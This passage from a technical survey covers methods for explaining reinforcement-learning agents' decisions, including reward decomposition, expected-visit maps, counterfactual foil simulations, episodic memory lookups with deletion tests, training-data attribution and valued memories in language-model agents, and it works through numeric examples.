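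Other recent work uses the parts mainly to help agents learn. *SLAC* (2025) trains real robots with a separate Q-value for each reward term, such as reaching a place or avoiding collisions. It also learns which dimensions of an action affect each term and gives that term's Q-value only those dimensions. This should help explanations too, because a part can then differ between two actions only if they differ in dimensions that affect its reward term. The 2019 method is still used for explanation. The survey *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer* (2026) presents that method's learning rule and both of its explanations as the way to decompose rewards.

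### Learning the parts

Lu and colleagues obtained the Gopher agent's two parts with R-Mask, a method that is given only the total reward and learns to divide it. The designer chooses the number of parts. For each part, the network learns a mask that hides most of the state and predicts that part's reward from the rest. The predicted parts must add up to the observed reward, and further training terms keep the masks small and limit their overlap. People then check what each mask covers and name the parts. "Gopher" and "ground" are therefore interpretations, although the predicted rewards support them. In the state after the move left, the predicted parts were 0.827 and 0.199, against true values of 0.8 and 0.15.

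Lu and colleagues also tested R-Mask on a small grid where the true parts of the reward are known. The agent gets +2 for reaching a treasure and −2 for running into a monster. It stands between the two, with the treasure on its right.

| Move | Treasure part (true value) | Monster part (true value) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 2.288 (2) | −0.290 (0) | 1.998 |
| Left | 0.287 (0) | −2.189 (−2) | −1.902 |
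| Up | 0.312 (0) | −0.295 (0) | 0.017 |
| Down | 0.280 (0) | −0.262 (0) | 0.018 |

The sums are accurate, but the treasure part is nearly always about 0.3 too high and the monster part about 0.3 too low. Training on the total can't correct these errors, because they cancel in the sum. Each part's error also mostly cancels when two actions are compared. The differences between right and left are 2.00 and 1.90, close to the true 2 and 2. Q-values are affected more, because they add up the error over every future step. An action that led to a longer episode could then seem better for treasure and worse for monsters only because it took more time.

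Learning the parts is harder when the rewards depend on each other. In Ms. Pac-Man, the player can eat ghosts only after eating an energy pill, and the masks for ghosts and pills often looked alike. Lu and colleagues also found that the agent made the same choice from the masked state as from the full one 85% of the time in Gopher but only 66% of the time in Ms. Pac-Man.

Another option is to split the value by features of the state. *VRAIL* (Kim, Jang and Han, 2025) fits a simple formula to the value of each state, with a weight for each feature or pair of features. In a taxi task, the weights showed that having the passenger on board was an important subgoal. The weights explain why a state is valuable, but explaining a choice between two actions would still require comparing the states they lead to. The method also uses the fitted values to shape the reward, so it affects how the agent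 learns.

*IR³* (2026) splits a learned reward function into features to detect reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in ways its designers didn't intend. It first reconstructs the reward function as a neural network, then uses a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to describe the first one's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Because the reward is a linear function of that activity, each feature adds or subtracts a definite amount. This can show which features earn a high reward, but it splits the reward rather than the Q-value. To explain a choice between two actions, the agent would still have to learn how much of each feature to expect after each action.

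## Comparing the outcomes the agent expects from each action

An agent can learn which situations to expect after each action while it learns its Q-values. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) adds a second table that predicts the agent's future visits to every state-action pair. When asked why it didn't stay in room 0, the six-room robot can then describe the rooms it expected to pass through after each move.

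### A map of expected visits

Yau and colleagues call the new table a belief map. For each action a in each state s, the map H(s, a) holds one number for every state-action pair. That number is the discounted count of the times the agent expects to make that visit if it takes a now and then follows its policy. With Q-learning, the update is

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α [ 1(s, a) + γ H(s′, a⁺) − H(s, a) ]

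Here 1(s, a) is a map with a 1 for the current state and action and 0 everywhere else, and a⁺ is the action with the highest Q-value in the next state. This is the Q-learning rule with a record of the visit in place of the reward. The agent doesn't use the map to choose actions, so it learns the same Q-values with or without the map.

The table shows the finished maps for room 0, assuming every move works, γ is 0.9 and the robot breaks ties in favor of the right door.

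| Expected visits | Go right | Go left | Stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room 0, stay | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Room 0, right door | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Right-hand route, first room, door onward | 0.9 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Right-hand route, second room, door to the table | 0.81 | 0 | 0.729 |
| Room 0, left door | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Left-hand route, first room, door onward | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Left-hand route, second room, door to the table | 0 | 0.81 | 0 |
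| **Q-value** | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.729 |

The Q-value is the sum of the expected visits, each multiplied by its reward. The agent earns a reward only for the two doors to the table, so the Q-value for going right is 0.81 × 1.

The program answers a contrastive question by subtracting one action's map from the other's. Subtracting the map for staying from the map for going right leaves −1 for the wasted move and small positive numbers along the right-hand route (0.1, 0.09 and 0.081). The robot takes the same route in both cases, but starts it one step later if it stays. Subtracting the map for going left from the map for going right leaves two entirely different routes, although the two actions have equal Q-values. The robot can therefore answer that both doors lead to the table equally fast.

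If both tables start at zero, the map always matches the Q-value. Each update keeps a share 1 − α of the old map and adds α times the sum of the current visit and the discounted map for the next state. Multiplying by the rewards turns the current visit into r and the next state's map into the next Q-value, which gives exactly the Q-learning update. So if the tables match before an update, they also match after it, even early in training when both are wrong.

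The proof also assumes that the state and action determine the reward. This isn't true in the six rooms with unreliable moves, where the same door may or may not lead to the table. Attaching the reward to extra states solves this. For blackjack, Yau and colleagues added four: going bust, and winning, tying or losing after the player stops taking cards.

The size of the maps is a more serious limitation. They hold only 18 × 18 = 324 numbers for the six rooms, but a taxi task with 500 states and six actions needs 3,000 × 3,000, or nine million.

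### Why the values alone are not enough

Yau and colleagues also prove that, in general, nobody can recover these outcomes from the values of an agent that has finished learning. In their example, an agent moves up or down from a starting state, reaches one of two rooms, and moves up or down again to finish. There is no discounting, and only the last move earns a reward.

| Q-value | Up | Down |
|---|---|---|
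| Start | 2 | 2 |
| Upper room | 2 | 1 |
| Lower room | 1 | 2 |

The agent can earn 2 through either room, so the starting state's value of 2 doesn't reveal which route it expects to take.

This version is incomplete, because a person usually asks about a particular action. Someone who knows that "up" leads to the upper room can find the best action there in the Q-table and work out the rest. But suppose that in a second world "up" leads from the start to the lower room and "down" leads to the upper one. Every Q-value is still correct, but after going up, a greedy agent goes up again in the first world and down in the second. No method that uses only the Q-values can distinguish these two futures.

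Yau and colleagues state the theorem for tasks with several optimal policies, but the proof depends on the explainer not knowing where actions lead, not on ties between policies. If the starting state had only one action, the optimal policy would be unique, and its Q-value of 2 would still fit either room.

A simulator supplies that knowledge, because the program can start test runs with the action and count the outcomes. A learned model of the environment does the same approximately. Recorded transitions can also be enough. Ruggeri and colleagues train their predictors on data from a more exploratory policy, so the data include actions that the finished policy never takes.

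However, a simulator can't recover an agent's mistaken expectations. Yau and colleagues trained a blackjack agent on a small, fixed set of past transitions. The agent's map overestimates the chance of going bust after taking a card, which explains why it stops too early. A simulation deals from the real deck, so it would show the actual chance of going bust rather than the agent's estimate.

### Blackjack, cart-pole and taxi

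The well-trained blackjack agent learned from 500,000 episodes. With 10 in hand and the dealer showing 7, its map for taking a card has peaks at the current hand and at 20. The first peak occurs because every future that follows from taking a card includes the current hand, and the second makes sense because 10 is the most common card value. The map also shows that the agent plans to keep taking cards until its total is high.

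In cart-pole, the agent balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. Yau and colleagues divided the positions and speeds into 162 states. A simulation from a given start always follows the same path, but the map spreads over many more states. They attribute this spread to the coarse states, each of which covers many real situations that the agent can't tell apart.

Two cart-pole agents make opposite choices in the same state. One was trained with Monte Carlo updates, which use the outcomes of complete episodes. It moves right because its map of expected outcomes links moving left with drifting toward the edge. The other was trained with Q-learning and moves left because its map links moving right with possible failure. The maps explain each agent's choice but don't show which move is safer.

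In the taxi task, the agent collects a passenger and drives to a destination. Early in an episode, the map overlays several possible routes, then narrows to the shortest one as the taxi gets closer. Comparing the best and second-best actions in one state revealed two equally good routes, as in the proof. In another state, the second-best action would have left the taxi stuck where it was.

Yau and colleagues also trained neural networks to predict the maps. Networks start with random outputs, so the guarantee no longer holds. In the taxi task, the contrasts between actions were noticeably fuzzier than those from the tables but showed similar intentions. The comparison is visual, so it's hard to say how much accuracy was lost. Multiplying a predicted map by the rewards and comparing the result with the Q-value would catch some errors but not all, because a map of the wrong route can have the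 right total.

### From one different move to a different plan

The map for a foil describes a single departure from the policy, which the agent may undo on its next move. Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) found this problem with a simulated highway car in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*. Their method, COViz, makes the car take its second-best action, lets it follow its policy for seven more steps, and shows the result beside what the car actually did. When they selected moments by the gap between Q-values, the car usually returned to its original path and the two videos looked almost identical, so they had to select moments by how different the later states were.

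In two studies of the videos, participants had to work out which of two rewards, such as speed or changing lanes, a car prioritized. The first study had 115 participants after exclusions, and the second had 49.

| Explanation | Correct, study 1 | Correct, study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of behavior only | 31% | not tested |
| COViz videos | 42% | 40% |
| Q-values split by reward | 45% | 48% |
| Videos and split Q-values | 64% | 63% |

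The combination was clearly best in both studies, although about half of the second group ranked it last. Amitai and colleagues describe each explanation alone as better than random. If every question had two possible answers, as their sample question does, guessing would score 50%, so each explanation alone may not have helped much.

A person often has a whole alternative plan in mind. *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) turns such a plan into a foil policy. In its example, an agent crosses a grid from the bottom left to the top right while avoiding traps, a forest and a monster. The user asks why the agent goes up and then right instead of going right until it reaches a wall and then up.

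The program adds a bonus to the agent's Q-values for the actions in the question:

Q_foil(s, a) = Q(s, a) + Q_user(s, a)

The agent then uses the new values to choose an action in its usual way. For a greedy agent, the bonus has to exceed the gap between the Q-values. For example, a foil policy that goes right instead of down from the starting square of Cruz's 3-by-4 grid world needs a bonus of more than 0.23.

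The bonus fades with distance d from the current state, in proportion to exp(−(d/σ)²). It falls to 37% of its full strength at a distance of σ and to almost nothing at 3σ, so the agent gradually returns to its own policy. The designer can also let the foil policy take a different action now if that gives it more chances to follow the user's plan later.

The printed formula for the bonus doesn't reliably make the user's action more likely. The bonus is proportional to the immediate reward of the user's action minus that of the agent's own action. In most squares of the grid, every move has the same immediate reward, so the bonus is zero and the foil policy is the same as the original. A move into the forest has a lower reward, so if the user asks about one, the bonus is negative and makes that move even less likely. A bonus based on the gap in Q-values would avoid both problems.

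To produce an explanation, the program follows these steps:

1. It simulates both policies for a set number of moves, using a known or learned model of the environment.
2. Classifiers translate the visited states and results into terms such as "next to a trap" or "at the goal."
3. The program removes the consequences that both policies share.
4. It puts the rest into a sentence template, with good and bad outcomes marked separately.

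The robot might then say that its own route reaches the goal, while the user's route ends next to the monster. Removing shared consequences keeps the answer short but hides differences of degree. If one route crosses a single forest square and the other crosses five, "in the forest" appears in both lists of consequences, so the robot omits it.

In a pilot study, van der Waa and colleagues showed 82 people pairs of example explanations for this grid and asked which helped them more. Participants tended to prefer explanations that gave plenty of information, and they tended to prefer explanations of the whole policy to explanations of a single action. The authors point out that the best next move was usually obvious in such a simple task. The study measured preferences, so it doesn't show whether the explanations helped people predict what the agent would do.

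### Building the predictions into the choice

An accurate comparison of what follows two actions may not explain why the agent prefers one of them, because the agent may have ignored the difference. Lin, Lam and Fern (2020) make this objection to foil-policy simulations in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, and avoid it by changing the agent. Their network first predicts future quantities with a clear meaning, such as damage to a base or a safe landing, and then calculates the Q-value from those predictions alone.

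If the calculation is a simple weighted sum, each prediction's contribution to a preference is its weight times the difference between the two actions. Lin and colleagues also allow more complicated calculations:

Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) = Σ θ_i [ G_i(s, a) − G_i(s, b) ]

G_i is prediction i, and θ_i is the average effect on the Q-value of a small change in G_i, taken along the straight line from the predictions for b to the predictions for a. The contributions add up to the full gap between the Q-values, so the program can shorten the list as it does with separate rewards.

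The agents did as well as ordinary deep Q-learning agents in cart-pole and Lunar Lander. In Tug of War, a strategy game built on StarCraft II, an agent with 17 predictions consistently won nearly all its games. The explanations also exposed mistakes. Near the right edge of the track, a cart-pole agent correctly pushed left to stay on it. In the mirror-image situation near the left edge, it pushed left again and went off the track. The explanation showed that the pole's angle influenced this choice more than the boundary did. A Tug of War agent lost its lower base because it was saving money to attack in the upper lane. It had never lost to an attack in the lower lane during training.

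### Asking a world model what should have been different

Some agents learn a world model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action, and train their policy partly or entirely inside it. This model can simulate a foil without a separate simulator. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) argues that users who wanted a different action often already know what it would have led to, and need to know what would have had to be different for the agent to choose it.

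They therefore add a reverse world model to DreamerV3, an agent that learns from images. The reverse model trains on the same experience in reverse order, and predicts the earlier state from the later state and the action between them. The user names the desired action, and the model generates an image of the situation in which the agent would have expected to take it.

Singh and colleagues tested this with 70 people, who watched agents fail to make coffee in a small game world because an object had changed. Each person had to pick the object and what had happened to it from 16 possible combinations. One group also saw the generated pictures.

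| Change | Correct with pictures | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Non-essential object removed | 27% | 3% |
| Essential object moved | 86% | 33% |
| Essential object blocked | 62% | 27% |
| Essential object removed | 84% | 42% |
| All four | 65% | 27% |

The improvement is large, and the pictures didn't make people slower. But Singh and colleagues deliberately overfitted the agents to one fixed layout for each task, so the generated pictures mostly had to reproduce that layout, and participants could look for the difference. The other group had no picture of the original layout, so the study can't show whether the reverse model helped more than an ordinary screenshot from training would have.

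The reverse model also predicts which state usually came before an action in the training data. The current policy might not choose that action in that state, because some of the actions in the data may have come from exploration or an earlier policy. A direct test would be to give the agent the generated picture and check whether it picks the requested action.

### When the simulated alternative is wrong

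A learned model, like a success count, is usually based on less data about the foil than about the chosen action. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested the accuracy of the learned model that MuZero uses for planning. They trained 20 or 30 agents on each of three tasks and compared the models' predicted rewards with the real ones. The predictions got worse as the policy being evaluated moved further from the one that had collected the data. MuZero's planning partly avoids this problem because it favors actions that already have a high probability under its policy, where the model is more accurate. A "why not" question is about an action with a low probability, so the model's predictions for it are likely to be less accurate.

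Singh and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation. Their reverse model depends on the states the agent saw in training, and world models can lose information about how parts of the environment work if the policy doesn't need it. A generated picture can look convincing despite either problem.

Errors also accumulate over a long simulation. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time gets all 20 steps of a simulation right only about 36% of the time. Ruggeri and colleagues avoid this by predicting each future step directly. In a taxi task with fuel and traffic, their mean squared errors were below 0.001 for both chosen and unchosen actions. But the worst errors were much larger for unchosen actions. For the probability of dropping off the passenger at a given step, the largest error averaged 0.12 for chosen actions and 0.44 for unchosen ones.

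Showing only the most likely future, as van der Waa and colleagues suggest, can mislead even when the model is perfect. In one state of the taxi task, going south can deliver the passenger in about seven steps, but there is roughly a 50% chance that traffic will make the taxi run out of fuel first. Each move has only a 10% chance of getting stuck, so the most likely future contains no traffic. The explanation would therefore show a successful trip and omit the main risk, running out of fuel.

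Showing one random future for each action can also make the comparison misleading. According to *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), two plausible simulations may differ in hidden background factors as well as in the action. If traffic appears only in the simulation of the alternative action, that action looks worse for a reason unrelated to the choice. To avoid this, the program can average many simulations or use the same random events for both actions.

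A user may want to know what would have happened on a particular occasion if the agent had acted differently. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that a model trained only on what happened after the actions taken can't answer this in general, however much data it has. Suppose a hidden disturbance U is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. Action A always produces U, and action B follows one of two rules: it always produces U, or it always produces 1 − U. Both rules give the same spread of results in the data, but if A produced 0.9, B would have produced 0.9 under the first rule and 0.1 under the second.

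With an extra assumption about the physics, the observed outcome can fill the gap:

estimated outcome of the foil = observed outcome + predicted outcome of the foil − predicted outcome of the chosen action

For example, the model predicts that a boat heading north will move 10 meters north, but a current also carries it 3 meters east. If the model predicts 10 meters east for an eastward heading, the corrected estimate is 13 meters east. On four simulated systems, this correction raised the share of variance explained in the true alternative outcomes from 38–46% to 86–96%. It fails when the disturbance changes the strength of the action, as with a worn motor that delivers only part of each command, and it can fail when objects collide.

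*Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of comparison during training to separate the effect of an action from luck. For explaining a choice, however, the average prediction is usually the right one to report. The boat had no information about the current when it chose its heading, so a corrected estimate can show that another heading would have turned out better, but that estimate can't have been a reason for the choice.

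## Agents that consult stored episodes when they choose

A past episode can be a reason for a choice only if the agent uses it when choosing. The six-room robot keeps its list of moves only for explanations, so deleting the list would change its answers but not its route. Other agents look up past episodes before every action, and deleting one of those episodes can change what they do. When such an agent cites an earlier episode to explain a choice, anyone with access to its memory can delete that episode and check whether the choice changes.

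### Repeating the best result so far

Blundell, Uria and colleagues (2016), in *Model-Free Episodic Control*, built an agent that tries to repeat whatever has worked best. It has a table with one entry for each action it has tried in each state. When an episode ends, the program works backward through it and updates every entry:

Q_EC(s, a) ← the larger of Q_EC(s, a) and R

R is the return the agent got in this episode after taking action a in state s. If the table has no entry yet for that state and action, the program stores R. The agent normally takes the action with the highest entry.

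Episodic control learns much faster than ordinary Q-value learning. After two successes by the same route, the six-room robot's SARSA values in room 0 were all still zero. With episodic control, a single success would give the three doors on the route values of 0.81, 0.9 and 1. The robot could then explain that it went right because it had once reached the table in three moves that way, and this would be the actual reason for its choice.

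If the agent has never tried an action in the current state, it averages the entries for that action in the k most similar states. Blundell and colleagues set k to 11 for five Atari games and to 50 for Labyrinth, a set of three-dimensional mazes. An explanation can therefore cite a single past episode when the agent has already taken the same action in the same state, but otherwise the estimate draws on up to 11 or 50 episodes. The agent found an exact match for about 60% of state-action pairs in Q*bert, but only about 10% in Frostbite and less than 0.1% in Labyrinth.

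The agent learned faster than its competitors at the start of all five Atari games, although some of them later overtook it in Q*bert and River Raid. Its weakness is that it can overvalue an action that succeeded by luck. For example, the six-room robot, whose moves are unreliable, might try to leave the level from room 1 but slip into the room next to the table and then reach the table. The exit's entry would become 0.9, the same as the correct door's, and later failures could not lower it. Yet by the earlier hand calculation, the correct door leads to success about 90% of the time and the exit about 9%.

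Blundell and colleagues acknowledge that their rule doesn't suit environments with much randomness, where it makes the agent seek risks. A robot that took the exit could truthfully explain that taking it once led to the table. The explanation would be faithful to what produced the choice, but the reason would be a bad one.

### Learning which situations are alike

The 2016 agent relies on a fixed measure of similarity for states it hasn't seen. One version compresses each screen into 64 numbers by a random projection, which can lose a few crucial pixels. *Neural Episodic Control* (Pritzel, Uria and colleagues, 2017) replaced this measure with a learned one. A neural network turns each screen into a list of numbers, called a key, and is trained so that the keys help predict returns.

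The agent has a separate memory for each action, with up to 500,000 entries. Each entry has a key and a value. To evaluate an action, the program finds the 50 entries with the closest keys and takes a weighted average of their values:

Q(s, a) = Σ w_i v_i, where w_i = k_i / Σ k_j and k_i = 1 / (d_i² + 0.001)

v_i is the value of entry i, and d_i is the distance between its key and the current one. Halving the distance makes an entry count about four times as much, unless the distance is already tiny.

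Across 57 Atari games, Neural Episodic Control reached a median score of 54.6% of the human level after 10 million frames. The 2016 method, Model-Free Episodic Control, reached 45.4%, and a deep Q-learning agent that replays its more informative experiences more often reached 22.4%. After 40 million frames, or 185 hours of play, the deep Q-learning agent scored 89.0% and Neural Episodic Control scored 83.3%.

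The learned memory is harder to quote in an explanation. A new entry's value combines the rewards from the next 100 steps with the agent's own estimate of everything after that, and further training changes both the value and the key. An entry with a value of 12 therefore doesn't mean that the agent once collected 12 points. The entries also contain keys instead of screen images, so the program would have to store the images separately to show a person the earlier case.

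Memories that people can read might make an agent's choices easier to explain. *Agentic Episodic Control* (2025) uses a language model to add meaning to the agent's states, on the grounds that human episodic memories also contain prior knowledge and semantic detail.

### Deleting a memory to test an explanation

Suppose a delivery robot at a junction uses the weighted lookup with three memories per action, and the 0.001 in the formula is small enough to ignore.

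| Memory | Action | Distance | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right | 1 | 2/3 | 0.9 |
| B | Right | 2 | 1/6 | 0.3 |
| C | Right | 2 | 1/6 | 0.6 |
| D | Left | 1 | 2/3 | 0.6 |
| E | Left | 2 | 1/6 | 1.0 |
| F | Left | 2 | 1/6 | 0.8 |

The value of going right is 0.60 + 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.75. The value of going left is 0.40 + 0.17 + 0.13 = 0.70, so the robot goes right.

We can now delete one memory at a time, recalculate the weights and see whether the robot changes its mind.

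| Deleted | Right | Left | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.70 | Right |
| A | 0.45 | 0.70 | Left |
| B | 0.84 | 0.70 | Right |
| C | 0.78 | 0.70 | Right |
| D | 0.75 | 0.90 | Left |
| E | 0.75 | 0.64 | Right |
| F | 0.75 | 0.68 | Right |

The explanation "I went right because of A" passes the test, but "I went right because of C" fails because deleting C makes going right look better. It fails even though the robot retrieved C, and C is an episode of going right that ended fairly well.

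Memory D matters as much as A, although it is about the foil, going left. A good answer to "why right rather than left?" therefore includes both that going right worked well in the most similar earlier case and that going left had a mediocre result in the most similar case where the agent tried it. An explanation that listed only memories of the chosen action would omit D.

This lets us test a case-based explanation in a way that we can't test a success rate kept only for explaining. We can use the claim that A mattered to predict what the robot will do without A, then check the prediction with one more lookup.

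The test is more complicated with a large memory. When the program deletes an entry, the next closest one takes its place. If 50 entries had equal weights and values between 0 and 1, replacing one could change the average by at most 0.02. Most single deletions would therefore not change the agent's choice, so it makes more sense to delete all the entries from one episode together.

Duplicates can also hide a memory's influence. If the robot had two identical copies of A, deleting either one would leave the situation in the first table, and the robot would still go right. Testing the copies one at a time would suggest that neither mattered, but deleting both would make the robot go left.

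Deleting an entry removes only its direct effect on this choice. With neural episodic control, the agent may have used that entry to calculate the values of other entries, and the same experience helped train the network that produces the keys. The test can therefore show whether a stored memory changed the decision, but not what the agent would have done if the episode had never happened.

### A small memory for difficult states

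Blakeman and Mareschal (2022), in *Generating Explanations from Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Episodic Memory*, used a much smaller memory and designed an explanation method around it. Their agent pairs a neural network with a self-organizing map, a set of units that each store one state and an estimate of its value. The network learns slowly and generalizes over many states, while the map learns quickly and keeps individual states distinct.

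The map moves its units more strongly toward a state when the network's prediction for that state has a large error. The memory therefore tends to fill up with states that the network evaluates badly, such as two neighboring squares where only one carries a penalty.

To evaluate a state, the agent finds the closest stored state and mixes the two estimates:

V = β V_memory + (1 − β) V_network

The weight β is an exponential function of the negative distance between the current state and the stored one. It is 1 for an exact match and falls toward 0 as the distance grows. If the memory gives a value of 0.8, the network gives 0.2 and β is 0.7, the combined value is 0.62.

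The explanation is a short list from one test run after training:

1. At every step, the program records the closest memory, its value, β and the action the agent took.
2. If a memory appears more than once, the program keeps only the entry with the highest β.
3. It removes every entry with β below 0.5, because the network supplied most of the weight in those estimates.
4. It presents the remaining states and actions in the order in which the agent used them.

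Raising the threshold to 0.75 or 0.99 makes the list shorter. Blakeman and Mareschal compare the result to a cake recipe that gives the key steps but leaves out how to crack an egg. They say this explains what the key decisions were, rather than why the agent made them.

A high β doesn't prove that the memory affected the action. The network might have chosen the same action without it, and a memory with a β of only 0.4 could change the action when the options have similar values. A stronger version of the method would delete each memory on the list and check whether the action changes.

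That test might not be possible in all of their agents. An agent uses the mixed value to select actions directly only if it has no separately learned policy. One of their tasks, a car on a hill, has continuous actions, so its agent presumably does have a separate policy. The memory would then have influenced how the policy learned, but deleting it after training wouldn't change any of the agent's actions.

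States that are hard to evaluate also may not be the ones where the decision matters most. A state's value can be hard to predict even when every action there is equally good. Selecting moments by the gap between Q-values, covered in a later section, avoids this problem.

### Giving the explanation to another agent

Blakeman and Mareschal tested their lists by giving them to untrained agents. Whenever a new agent came close enough to a listed state, it could use the action and value listed for that state. The program could also load the list into the memories of new agents of the same design before training and prevent it from being overwritten.

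The first task used two grid worlds. Each step carried a penalty of 0.05, some squares carried a penalty of 1, and reaching the goal earned a reward of 1. Blakeman and Mareschal trained 12 agents for 1,000 episodes in each grid and took an explanation from the best agent every 200 episodes. They then gave each of the five explanations to a new group of 12 agents.

Agents with the final explanation solved both grids in about 250 episodes, much faster than agents without one. Explanations from earlier in training also helped agents learn quickly, but those agents usually ended up performing worse. The decisions listed in these earlier explanations came from an agent that hadn't yet found the best route, and apparently made it harder for the new agents to find it.

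In the second task, a car starts in a valley with an engine too weak to drive straight up the hill, so it has to roll back and forth to gain speed. Blakeman and Mareschal trained 50 agents and generated explanations from 20 test runs of the best one. They then gave each of 50 new agents one of these explanations at random. The new agents earned more on average and learned faster. The best of them did only about as well as the best agent without an explanation, so the explanations mainly helped more agents find a strategy that one agent had already found.

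To test the selection of memories, Blakeman and Mareschal gave another group the same number of memories chosen at random from those the best agent had used.

| Task | Selected memories | Random memories |
|---|---|---|
| Grid worlds | Much faster learning than with no explanation | Only slightly worse than selected memories |
| Car on a hill | Higher average reward and faster learning | Much worse than selected memories |

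In the grid worlds, most of the benefit therefore came from receiving some of the expert's states, actions and values, not from picking out the key decisions. The car results are better evidence for the β rule, probably because random memories cover little of the car's larger, continuous state space. A list also helped agents that used a different learning algorithm, so the benefit doesn't depend on the same kind of memory.

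These results show that the lists contain useful information about the task, but not that a person would understand them. Blakeman and Mareschal didn't test people. A new agent receives exact states and values in the format it already uses and only needs to measure distances. If the states were images and we rearranged the pixels of every image in the same way, the distances would stay the same. The agent could match its current state to the list just as well, but a person would see only noise.

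A person might also understand an explanation that an agent can't use, such as "Build up speed by rolling backward first," which contains no state, action or value that the new agents could load. Researchers could test whether the lists help people by asking them to predict the car's next action or drive the car themselves, given either selected or random memories.

### Tracing a decision to its training data

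Most trained agents don't look up old episodes when they choose, but their training data still shaped their policy. In *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories*, Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) ask which parts of that data a decision depends on. Their agents learn offline from a fixed collection of trajectories, which are recorded sequences of states, actions and rewards, so the researchers can remove some trajectories and train again.

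Removing trajectories one by one would take far too long, so the method works with groups:

1. A neural network turns each trajectory into a list of numbers, and a clustering algorithm groups similar trajectories.
2. For each group, the program trains a new agent on all the data except that group, with the same settings as the original.
3. For the decision in question, it compares the new agents' actions with the original agent's action and keeps the groups whose removal changed the action most.
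4. If several groups tie, it picks the one whose removal changes the overall data least.
5. It shows the user three trajectories from that group that best match the current situation.

Retraining the agent without a group of experiences shows what it would have done if it had never had them, which deleting a stored memory does not. The agent must be completely retrained for each group, which meant ten retrainings in a grid world, eight in the submarine game Seaquest, and ten for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot.

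In the grid world, removing one group of trajectories changed between 2% and 14% of the agent's actions. Deshmukh and colleagues found that groups about reaching goals and avoiding lava had the greatest effect. The method traced decisions to only three of the ten groups, and some of the trajectories it selected never came near the square where the agent made the decision.

The Seaquest results are harder to interpret because the new agent chose a different action about 90% to 94% of the time, whichever group was missing. If almost any removal changes almost every action, a changed action is weak evidence about the removed group. Retraining on all the data with a different random seed would show how much the actions vary when nothing is removed, and removing random groups of the same size would show whether the clusters matter.

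The tie-breaking rule may also have had a lot of influence. The two groups whose removal changed the Seaquest data least received 57% of the attributions. Removing either group slightly raised the agent's estimate of its return from the start, from 86.0 for the original agent to 87.3 and 89.2 for the new ones. Deshmukh and colleagues write that the original agent matched or exceeded all the others on this measure, but their own Seaquest figures contradict this.

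They also asked 10 people who knew the grid world to pick the trajectory that best explained an action. In 70% of cases, the participants picked one that the method had selected. In a second task, the participants considered one of the selected trajectories no more relevant than a random one. These judgments are weak evidence for or against the method, because an experience can influence an agent without looking relevant to a person.

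Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'* and found that its claims held only in part. They could not support the claim that people can identify the trajectories behind a decision, because the original experiments were too limited. They also pointed out that the method attributes each decision to a single group of trajectories, while several groups may have contributed.

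Later work tries to make the clusters more useful. *Know your Trajectory* (2025) notes that people can find them hard to interpret. *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Rishav, Nath and colleagues, 2025) attributes actions to shorter segments, because a long trajectory may mix several behaviors. The segments can't be too short, though. *TREX* (2026), which develops trajectory explanations for agents with several objectives, points out that an agent's decision usually results from a sequence of experiences, not from independent data points.

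### Language-model agents with valued memories

Episodic memory has also become common in agents built on language models. *MemRL* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attaches a learned Q-value to each stored episode. The agent improves by learning which episodes are worth giving to the language model, which itself never changes.

Each memory has three parts: the request the agent was working on, a summary of what it did, and a Q-value. Retrieval has two phases. The program first finds the stored requests most similar to the new one and discards any below a minimum similarity. It then ranks the remaining memories by

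score = (1 − λ) × similarity + λ × Q

Both quantities are standardized, so each is measured in standard deviations above or below the average. The program adds the highest-ranked memories to the model's input. Zhang and colleagues got their best results with λ at 0.5.

After the attempt, the program updates every memory it used with the reward r:

Q ← Q + α (r − Q)

If success brings a reward of 1 and failure brings 0, Q estimates the chance of success when the agent uses that memory. This estimate is very similar to the six-room robot's learned success probability, and its noise has the same upper limit. Unlike the robot's probability, it helps determine what the agent does.

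On new tasks in coding, operating systems, databases and a simulated household, the agent succeeded 79.4% of the time on average. The best competing memory system reached 76.6%, and the models without memory reached 70.9%.

The retrieval log contains everything needed to work out why the agent used one memory rather than another. Suppose memory M is 1 standard deviation above average in similarity and 1 below in Q-value, while memory N is 0.2 below in similarity and 0.8 above in Q-value. Setting λ to 0.5 weights the two equally, so M scores 0 and N scores 0.3. The agent used N rather than M because N's higher Q-value outweighed its lower similarity.

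The Q-value is less informative about whether the memory helped. If the model can already solve a certain kind of task 90% of the time, a useless memory that the program retrieves only for those tasks will end up with a Q-value near 0.9. Zhang and colleagues found that success rates rose from 21.5% for the lowest Q-values to 88.1% for the highest, but easy tasks could account for part of this rise. Measuring a memory's contribution requires comparing attempts with and without it.

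Memories used together cause a similar problem. If the program retrieves three memories and only one is useful, a success raises the Q-values of all three. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest Shapley values, which average a memory's contribution over all combinations of the others. For three memories, this means testing the agent several times with each of eight combinations.

About 12% of the memories with the highest Q-values come from failed attempts. Zhang and colleagues argue that a near miss can contain a useful lesson. If so, an explanation that mentioned only past successes would omit some of the agent's most useful experience.

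The log doesn't record how the model used the summaries in its input. The model may follow one, combine several, or ignore them all and rely on what it learned in training. Even if a command exactly matches a retrieved episode, the model might have produced it without that episode.

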